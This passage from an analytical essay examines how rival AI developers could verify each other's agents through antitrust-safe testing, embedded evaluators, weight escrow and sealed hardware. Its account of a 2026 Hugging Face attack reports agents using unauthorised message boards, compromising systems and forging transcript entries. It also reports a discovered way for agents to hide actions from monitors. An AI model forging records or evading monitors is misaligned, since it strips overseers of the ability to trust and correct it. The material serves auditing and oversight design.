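The idea comes from a single essay whose author calls it rough, and there is no public sign that any developer supports it. A company with the best internal model would give up a great deal, because a competitor's researchers would learn what its model can do and where it fails, and could use it to speed up their own work. Anthropic objected to that kind of use when OpenAI's engineers used Claude Code. The essay concedes that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first by letting slower companies catch up.

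A could also technically comply with the rule by serving a weakened model or charging a price nobody would pay. A regulator would have to set the terms and decide which companies qualify. But the rule does not depend on a rival's verdict, so B gains nothing under it by exaggerating a fault. If B publishes safety findings, they need the same checks as under Musk's plan, but checking them is harder because the public can't try the model.

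### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists partly to prevent collusion between rivals, and a safety test can bring together the same people who could collude. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) examined proposals for cooperation between AI developers and argued that careful design can reduce the conflict with that law.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty apply to joint conduct, so the first legal question is whether A and B are acting together. Neither provision is likely to apply if A reads B's findings and decides alone to postpone its model, but both provisions may apply if A and B promise each other to postpone, even if nothing is written down. In the EU, exchanging sensitive information can be enough by itself, because a company that knows its rival's plans can hardly ignore them when making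 its own.

The next step is to look at what they exchange. The ratings below are rough estimates based on how the law treats other industries.

| What A and B exchange | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future prices | Very high | Each can stop trying to undercut the other |
| A joint promise to delay a model | Very high | It limits what both will sell |
| Release dates and training schedules | High | Each can slow down without fear of being overtaken |
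| Test results on an unreleased model | Moderate | They hint at what is coming and when |
| Safety results on a model already on sale | Low | Customers could run many of the same tests |
| A security flaw that both need to fix | Low | Both still compete once they have fixed it |

US courts condemn price-fixing without asking whether it caused harm, and EU law treats it similarly. For most other cooperation between companies, US courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, which is a helpful precedent for exchanging safety findings.

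Good intentions are a weaker defence under competition law than engineers may expect. A US engineering society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because competitors cannot justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. EU law allows some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers, but the companies must show that the restriction is necessary and leaves real competition in place.

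The closest parallel to an agreed slowdown may be a European case about diesel cars. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others. Agreeing to hold back a technology was enough to break the law, even though the companies had not fixed prices. But the Commission had no concerns about some of their other technical cooperation, such as common quality standards for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

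This does not necessarily make "pacing" a cartel. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the frontier companies had settled on the word by August and had joined forces to sign a letter called Pacing the Frontier. About 1,400 employees of such companies signed it. Its central claim is that society may need the option of buying time, and it does not promise to delay a particular model. US law also gives companies wide freedom to ask the government together for rules, even rules that would restrict competition. A company that pauses some of its own work, as OpenAI did, needs no agreement with anyone.

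The charge would become serious if the companies agreed among themselves who would pause, and for how long. Musk's regular calls could then look bad in court, even if nobody had mentioned a release date, because investigators look for patterns such as calls followed by simultaneous delays. Companies that want a binding slowdown would be much safer asking for a law that requires it than arranging one privately.

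In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and offered no replacement at the time. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. The European Commission issued detailed guidelines in 2023, which treat exchanges of future prices and similar plans as especially serious. It can also give informal guidance on new questions.

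Before a direct test, counsel for A and B would probably ask for a written purpose limited to safety and a list of banned subjects (prices, customers, launch plans). A lawyer should attend the calls. The testers should form a "clean team", a small group with no part in pricing or product decisions, which passes on only the safety findings. Each company should then decide separately how to respond, and keep a record showing that it did so. If the biggest companies test each other's models, smaller rivals should be able to join on fair terms, or the scheme could become a way of keeping them out.

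The clean team's members don't build products, so they have less use for what they see in B's model and less reason to want it to fail. But they are also likely to be less familiar with the model, and would need help from B's engineers to avoid mistakes like those OpenAI and Anthropic made.

### When a test is more than customer access

If A announces that it has tested B's agent, these questions help to show whether A saw more than any paying customer could.

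- Did B switch off filters or lift limits that would have stopped an ordinary customer?
- Did A see anything that B does not sell, such as an unreleased model or its full reasoning text?
- Did A test the agent with the system prompt and tools that B uses in practice?
- Could A keep its access after finding something bad, under an agreement separate from B's usual terms?
- Could A publish its findings without B's permission?

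The 2025 exercise clearly passes the first question. It fails the second and third.

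## Neutral inspectors and escrow

A's clean team still works for A, and B may not want anyone paid by A to have access to its agent. The two companies could instead hire independent inspectors, or leave a copy of each agent with a custodian. AI developers have recently begun to admit outside inspectors, but these report to the developer and the public, not to a competitor.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal resources. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Evaluators have mostly had less freedom than this under their contracts.

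### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led OpenAI to let in three inspectors: two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. The inspection is unusually well documented. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in enough detail for readers to follow the work from contract to report.

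On 29 July the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and added a question about whether the agents' test had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded everything else, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. As the investigators make clear, they could therefore answer all seven questions correctly and still describe only part of the problem.

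OpenAI planned a two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning), which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, meant to include every agent that had used the main message board.

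They also had a copy of the message board, so they checked the transcripts against it by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Inspectors who depend on an owner's records could often use this method, because an owner who wanted to hide an agent would have to remove it from both records without leaving a mismatch.

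The agents had also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained forged entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The forgeries the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out more convincing ones that they had missed.

OpenAI did not let the investigators search its systems directly, so they had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

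Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also belonged to the company under inspection and accounted for about 5% of the attackers. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. An inspector working for two rivals should instead run an open-weight model from a third company on its own computers, so that neither rival controls the model and the third company never sees the logs.

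OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They worried that other developers might keep outsiders out after future incidents if the report made OpenAI regret inviting them, and they admit that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their findings, but a rival relying on those findings would want to know which decisions were affected.

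### Supervision and the right to publish

The same two organisations had already begun a more closely supervised review at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and issued them devices that never left the building. The researchers found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

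In June, OpenAI had even tighter control over publication. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Approval gives the model's owner more power than redaction does, because the owner can delay or block the whole report without identifying a secret in it.

An inspector can also judge the redactions if it sees the text with and without them. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might carry out sabotage, Anthropic supplied both versions. An inspector between rivals could compare the two versions and tell B whether the passages A removed would change the conclusion.

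### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first stage of its embedded evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quote the terms. In the table below, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees | Limits and reporting |
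|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Sets its own priorities within the run; the scope of a second study is still open |
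| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal computation | Internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo has published the most about its terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, but Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, and Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

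Apollo can't publish a claim made in an interview on the interviewee's word alone. If an OpenAI engineer said that a training run had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo would have to find independent evidence, for example in the training records, or get OpenAI to confirm the claim formally. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not be able to tell whether OpenAI was protecting a training method or its reputation.

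Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall well short of that promise, since OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and decides whom they may interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, the assessors cannot access the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

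The criticism is a fair judgement of Altman's promise, but a rival with a single question might manage with less access. The owner's choice of witnesses is a more serious problem for a rival, because B could offer only engineers who never worked on the part that worries A.

### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had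 already committed to far more, and nobody had a good answer.

These accounts don't contradict each other, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that the company conceals too much. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, Mowshowitz thinks they could make the remaining staff more cautious with outsiders. An engineer who isn't sure what she may tell an inspector will probably say very little. Before an inspection, A and B should each give their staff a written list of permitted subjects and promise not to punish anyone for answering honestly about them.

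### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

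Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. Those on the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on this level while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Evaluators on the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is on the third level.

Anthropic had announced its first embedded evaluator in September: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty's work will include testing models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Faculty would have access comparable to an employee's, though the details were still to be worked out. Anthropic later told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators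 it has not worked with before. This protects secrets while the two sides get to know each other, but it also lets the company decide when an evaluator that might criticise it has earned the right to publish freely.

### Keeping one client's secrets from another

Developers fear that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing two precautions with evaluators in October. The developer's employees could watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator placed with one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time.

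Both precautions would cause problems in a mutual inspection. An employee of B who watches the inspectors will learn what A wants to test, and B's engineers may speak less openly with a colleague in the room. The ban on simultaneous work would require separate people to inspect A and B. The two teams could come from one firm, use the same tests and share only their results, but the firm would need twice as many specialists, who are scarce.

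Some competitors already trust the same outsider with some of their secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They couldn't veto the report, but each could redact its own information or leave without a public announcement. The option to leave probably made it easier to join. Two rivals inspecting each other couldn't allow that option, because one could learn the results for the other's agent and then quietly withdraw its own.

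A shared inspector also has to keep what it learns from being stolen. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Apollo Research limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but B would have to rely on the inspector to follow them.

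### How much assurance an audit provides

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a light check from a thorough one. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Auditors at the higher levels rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company, including its internal use of AI, security and decision-making.

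Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches best practice as of January 2026, as a minimum for all frontier AI. They set AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 beyond what current technology and organisations can achieve. Auditors can rule out deception serious enough to matter only at AAL-4.

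This is a problem for rivals, since A wants an inspection precisely because B might deceive it. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how far current practice is from AAL-4. The investigators found no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they relied partly on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete and unredacted. METR's access at Anthropic may be closer to AAL-2, because METR's staff can look for themselves in many of the places where an employee could.

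The levels apply to a company's safety and security as a whole, and ruling out deception about a single agent might take less. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For A and B, a new system prompt should be enough to invalidate a pass.

### Who is neutral when the inspected company pays

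Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. Anthropic told AFP that the work was too urgent to wait, and that long-term funding should come from a common fund or from governments (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, evaluators must not belong to AI developers, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, so it seems to fail the second condition. The conditions would still allow a fixed fee, but an evaluator paid this way has a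 reason to be lenient if it hopes for a new contract next year.

METR takes no fee from the developers it assesses. It did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to get through the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator that refuses money still needs access, which a developer can withdraw. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so.

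Neutrality between rivals is also harder to achieve than independence from one company. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This is a good answer to members of the public who worry that Anthropic bought a favourable report. It would do less to reassure OpenAI if METR had to judge between the two companies' agents, because friends and former colleagues can influence an evaluator without paying it.

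Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want an official body to audit the auditors. A and B could add a protection the public doesn't have by choosing the inspector together and each paying half in advance, so that neither could reward it for a lenient report on its own agent. If they couldn't agree on an inspector, each could nominate one person and have the two nominees choose a third, as companies often do in arbitration.

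### What a public report is worth to a rival

In its project at OpenAI, Apollo tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, which matters to the public and to OpenAI. But if rival developers A and B share a disk pool, A mainly fears that B has told its agent to cheat. An agent that takes A's disk space on B's orders is doing what its developer intends, so it could pass all of Apollo's tests.

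Public reports also tend to describe a model or a training run, not the agent that A will meet, and results don't carry over easily from one to the other. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is hard to make results meaningful outside the test setting. A and B will also be interacting with each other, and Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less certain with each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents together.

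A can still learn from a published report whether B's monitoring works, whether B's agents have ever got out of control, and how B treated the inspectors. The report might also show what the agents' training rewarded. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should examine checkpoints, reward signals and training data, because tests of the finished model may miss scheming. If the records showed that B's agent earned rewards for exploiting trading partners, A would have good reason to refuse access to its disks.

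A would learn more from a private report on its own question. Accountants already produce similar reports through "agreed-upon procedures", in which they carry out checks the parties have chosen and report what they found, without giving an overall opinion. A and B could have an inspector read both system prompts, confirm that neither contains an instruction to close the disks early, and run a thousand sharing games with each agent. The inspector would send the results only to the two companies. To run A's tests without showing them to B, the inspector would need a copy of B's agent on a computer that B doesn't control.

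### How software escrow works

Companies have left copies of valuable software with custodians for decades. Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records in a program from a small supplier. The hospital has only the version that computers run, which programmers can't easily repair, so if the supplier goes bankrupt, the hospital could be left with software that nobody can maintain. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who will release it to the hospital if the supplier can no longer maintain the program.

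The supplier has to deposit everything a competent programmer would need, including instructions for building the program, a list of the other software the program depends on, and any passwords. It makes a new deposit when it updates the product. Otherwise the hospital could end up with the source code of a version it stopped using years ago.

The cheapest way for the agent to check a deposit is to confirm that the files open and match the supplier's list. A better check is to build the program from the deposit on a clean computer, which will reveal a missing component. The best is to compare the resulting program with the one the hospital is running. Customers often pay only for the cheapest check, and may not discover that something is missing until the people who could supply it have gone.

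The contract lists the events that allow a release, such as bankruptcy or a failure to fix serious faults. When the hospital believes one has happened, it writes to the agent, who informs the supplier. The supplier usually has a couple of weeks to object. If it doesn't, the agent hands over the code, which the hospital may use only to maintain its own system. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or a court decides. Since 1988, US bankruptcy law has let customers keep their rights under a licence and a related escrow agreement when a bankrupt supplier tries to abandon the contract.

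Under this arrangement, the supplier can accept that the hospital may eventually receive its code because the hospital doesn't sell software. But if B could obtain its rival A's weights by proving that A had cheated, B would have a strong reason to accuse A. A custodian between rivals should therefore use the deposit for agreed tests and never release it to the other side. If the companies want a penalty for cheating, they can also put money in escrow.

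### When a court makes adversaries open their files

Courts sometimes order adversaries to let each other inspect their code. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, including trade secrets. The judge protects trade secrets with an order that limits who may see them and how they may be used.

The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for patent cases and other cases involving highly sensitive secrets. The owner of source code puts it on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room. The other side's outside lawyers and experts may read it there and request a limited number of printed pages, but can't copy it to another device. They have to name their experts beforehand so that the owner can object. Employees of a competitor don't qualify as experts, and anyone who reads the secrets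 may have to stay out of related patent work for two years. A person who breaks the order risks punishment by the court, which is a stronger deterrent than being sued for breach of contract.

The copyright suits against OpenAI extended these methods to training data. In 2024 OpenAI and a group of authors agreed that the authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data on a secured computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The visitors had to leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

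After suing OpenAI in December 2023, The New York Times searched the company's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folders and file names, so the newspaper's experts had to repeat much of their work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a change of settings that the newspaper had requested. When an inspector stores its work on the owner's machine, the owner can destroy it by mistake, and an outsider will find it very difficult to tell the mistake from sabotage.

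The two sides also fought over who would select the evidence. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and hand over only those relevant to the newspapers' claims. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. METR and Redwood had the same difficulty with the first 285 transcripts from OpenAI, but they could only ask the company for more.

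Newspapers and authors don't build AI models, so these cases put OpenAI at less risk than an inspection by a competitor. A lawsuit between two developers of self-driving cars is a closer parallel. In 2017 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, accused Uber of using trade secrets that a former Waymo engineer had taken. When they settled in 2018, Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential technology. An independent expert then reviewed Uber's software. In November 2019 Uber disclosed that the expert had found problems with some functions, which Uber would have to redesign or pay Waymo to license. The review gave Waymo an answer specific enough to act on without its own engineers having to read Uber's code.

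A and B could copy much of this in a contract, including the locked room, the approved experts and an arbitrator to settle disputes. But they couldn't recreate the pressure on Uber, which accepted the expert as part of ending a lawsuit it might have lost, whereas B can refuse to let anyone inspect its disks.

### What an escrow of weights would require

Suppose companies A and B each deposit an agent with a custodian, who will run the other company's tests on it. Each deposit would need to include the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the filters and the software that runs the model. The custodian would check that the agent starts and that it answers a set of sample requests as the deployed version does, though this is only rough evidence that the two are the same.

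The custodian could store the weights in encrypted form, with the key split between several people by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A real key is far too large to guess, but if it were 7, A could hide it in the rule 7 + 3*x*, where 3 is a random number, and count as on a clock with 11 hours, so that 13 becomes 2. Setting *x* to 1, 2 and 3 gives 10, 2 and 5, and A hands one of these values to each of three people. Any two of them can together work out the rule, much as two points determine a straight line, and recover the 7. One value alone is useless because it fits every possible key equally well.

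A then has to decide who holds the shares of the key. If opening the file takes two shares and only A and the custodian hold one, the custodian's staff can't open it without A, but A can stop the inspection at any time by withholding its share. If an independent trustee holds a third share, A can no longer block the tests, but the custodian and the trustee could open the file without A. The second arrangement suits a mutual inspection better, because under the first A could wait for the results on B's agent and then refuse to unlock its own. B should never hold a share of A's key, because it could then open the file with the help of just one other holder.

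Split keys protect the weights only in storage. An ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer can then copy them. The tests therefore need a room with no network connection, enough chips to run a large model, and at least two people watching each other. A and B would bring their tests on drives that stay in the room. Only the agreed results would leave, on paper or through a connection too slow to carry the weights. The custodian would also need engineers who could operate both companies' models, as Anthropic's trouble with OpenAI's tools showed, and A might have to send someone to help run its model.

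The companies should also decide beforehand how to handle a disputed result. If A's agent fails, A will want to see the tests, but it could then train the next version to pass them. The custodian could show A ten failures chosen at random out of, say, two hundred. That should reveal a broken test or a badly configured tool while keeping most of B's tests secret.

Liability for a leak may be the hardest part to settle. Suppose A's weights cost $2 billion to develop and the custodian has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year. The expected loss is $10 million a year, while an ordinary software escrow typically costs a few thousand dollars and limits the agent's liability to a correspondingly low amount. A custodian that accepted full liability would need a large insurer and would have to charge accordingly. Keeping the weights for a week instead of a year would cut the expected loss to about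 $190,000 if the risk were proportional to time, but the actual reduction would be smaller because moving the weights in and out is also risky. A custodian holding several companies' models in one place would also attract the state attackers that RAND thinks no developer could yet keep out.

If the weights leaked, A would have to show where they came from, since its own staff also had copies. A could make tiny changes to the custodian's copy in advance, without affecting how the model behaves, and look for them in the leaked file. But the deposited copy would then differ from the deployed model, so B could not confirm by direct comparison that the custodian had tested the right one.

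## Inspection inside sealed hardware

While a custodian runs A's model, only honesty and supervision stop the custodian's staff from copying the weights. A and B could replace the staff with a machine whose own operator can't see the data inside it. The machine's processor encrypts its working memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) compare six such products in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chips that run AI models. The big cloud companies already rent out such machines.

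### From an agreed program to erased secrets

A and B first agree on an inspecting program. It might play a thousand disk-sharing games against B's agent and output "pass" if the agent opens its disks in at least 990 of them. Both companies read the source code, build the program themselves and compute its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. This step relies entirely on people, because the hardware will run the program with no sign of a problem even if it tests for the wrong thing or contains a hidden instruction to copy weights into the output.

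The next step is attestation, a signed statement that a particular program is running in genuine sealed hardware. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains how it works. A sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine computes the hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash and the number together, using a key that the hardware protects. A checks the signature with the matching public key, which the chip's maker vouches for, and compares the hash with its own. The random number stops B from replaying an old statement after loading something else. B makes the same check separately. These checks detect a changed program because its hash is different, but they can't detect that a statement was signed with a stolen key.

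The companies load their secrets only after this check, because a company that loads its weights first may have handed them to an ordinary computer. They encrypt the secrets so that only the sealed program can read them. The program also signs hashes of the files it receives, which identify the exact files without revealing their contents. In Duddu and He's prototype, hashing a small language model took about a minute.

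The machine's behavior during the run must not leak information. A long answer takes longer to generate than a short one, so an operator who timed the run could learn something about the answer. Duddu and He prevent this by making the model produce the same amount of text every time and discarding the padding.

A separate filter then releases the agreed answer, signed together with the hashes of the program's inputs, and the machine erases the rest. The erasure is complete only if the program never saved a copy elsewhere and nothing remains in the chips' memory. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) note in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that Nvidia's H100 and H200 can't themselves guarantee that their memory is cleared, so operators have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again between uses.

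### NDAI agreements

The most developed proposal of this kind is for selling secrets. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) aims to solve Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay for it after seeing it.

In their model, a seller has an invention worth *ω*, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. Working alone, the seller could earn a fraction *α* of that value. A buyer could help realise the full value, but it can also take whatever the seller shows it and pay nothing. The seller therefore shows nothing and earns *αω*, and the buyer gets 0.

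Suppose each side sends an AI agent into sealed hardware. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention. The seller's agent shows the whole invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller at the same time. If either refuses or time runs out, the hardware deletes the session.

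Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from the deal equally, which makes the price

*αω* + ½(*ω* − *αω*) = ½(1 + *α*)*ω*

If A has a training method worth $10 million and could earn $4 million by using it alone, B pays $7 million. Each gains $3 million compared with A keeping the method to itself.

Their main theorem is that full disclosure at this price is then the only equilibrium, and that both sides prefer it to having no hardware. The theorem assumes that each agent does exactly what its owner wants, that the buyer's agent can tell what the invention is worth, and that the invention is not too valuable for the hardware to protect. It also assumes that the seller can withhold part of the invention but can't exaggerate it. Under these assumptions the result is not very surprising, because a seller has no reason to hide anything if the buyer can't take the invention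 without paying. The paper is more useful on what happens when the hardware or the agents fail.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between machines from several providers, so that a certain number of providers would have to collude to steal it. The secret is safe as long as each colluder's expected share of its value is no more than the colluder's expected penalty. Suppose three providers would have to collude, each break-in has a 50% chance of being noticed, and each provider would pay $100 million if any break-in were noticed. All three break-ins would go unnoticed one time in eight, so the theft would become profitable once the secret was worth more than $2.1 billion, which is roughly what the weights of a leading model cost to develop. But a spy agency won't pay the penalty, and splitting protects a secret mainly in storage, because one group of machines has to hold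 all of a model to run it at a reasonable speed.

If the invention is worth more than the hardware can protect, the seller discloses only part of it. That may work for a collection of training methods, which A could sell one at a time, but not for testing a model, because a model won't run with only half its weights.

Agents can also make mistakes about the price. If the buyer's agent offers too little, the seller's agent refuses and the deal is lost. If it offers too much, the budget limits how much the buyer overpays. In one example, the seller's share is 60% and the best possible invention is worth 1. The buyer's average profit falls to zero when the size of the errors reaches 0.4 without a budget limit, or 0.6 with one. Both sides can therefore still gain when the agents make fairly large errors. However, the model assumes the errors are random, whereas a real seller's agent would try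 to cause them.

An inspection is simpler than a sale in one respect, because the secret stays in the machine whatever the result. Stephenson and colleagues prefer showing a buyer the whole invention over proving selected facts about it, because the buyer may not know what to ask. For example, a buyer who wants a forklift might get proof that the thing for sale lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, pay for it, and receive an elephant. An inspection may need less exploring, because A knows fairly well what it wants to ask about B's disks. But B's agent can still have properties that A didn't think to ask about. A fixed set of games won't reveal that the agent keeps copies of the files it stores, unless someone thought of that beforehand.

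### Agents that forget

NDAI agreements depend on the buyer's agent forgetting what it saw if there is no deal. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies this ability in general. Game theory usually assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done, which is reasonable for people, who can't choose to forget. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, which a player can take in view of the others. Sealed hardware could let an AI agent erase chosen memories and show others that it has done so.

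Formally, the pill merges situations that the player could previously tell apart. The player can't recover the lost information later, but does remember taking the pill. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, an American spy in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of US agents. If the KGB could forget the names whenever it declined to buy, the spy could safely show it the list. Schlegel and Sun also expect forgetting to help with information that a buyer may use only once, and with bargaining in which each side delays to build a reputation for toughness.

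In the server sale, B's agent could read that A's minimum is $60 and forget it afterwards. That would protect A in next year's sale but not in this year's, because the agent would offer $61 while it still knew the minimum. A therefore still needs a rule that binds the agent during that time.

B also remembers the outcome. If its agent inspects A's training method and declines to buy it for $1 million, B learns that the method is probably worth less than that to it, or that its own engineers already have something similar. A can trust that the agent has forgotten what it saw only if no copy exists outside the sealed machine, so the agent has to enter without a network connection and leave nothing behind.

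### A trusted model as the go-between

In an NDAI agreement, each side has its own agent. Shumailov and colleagues instead propose a single model that both sides trust, which reads both sets of secrets and gives an answer. Their simplest example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs (two whole numbers) and the only permitted outputs ("first" or "second").

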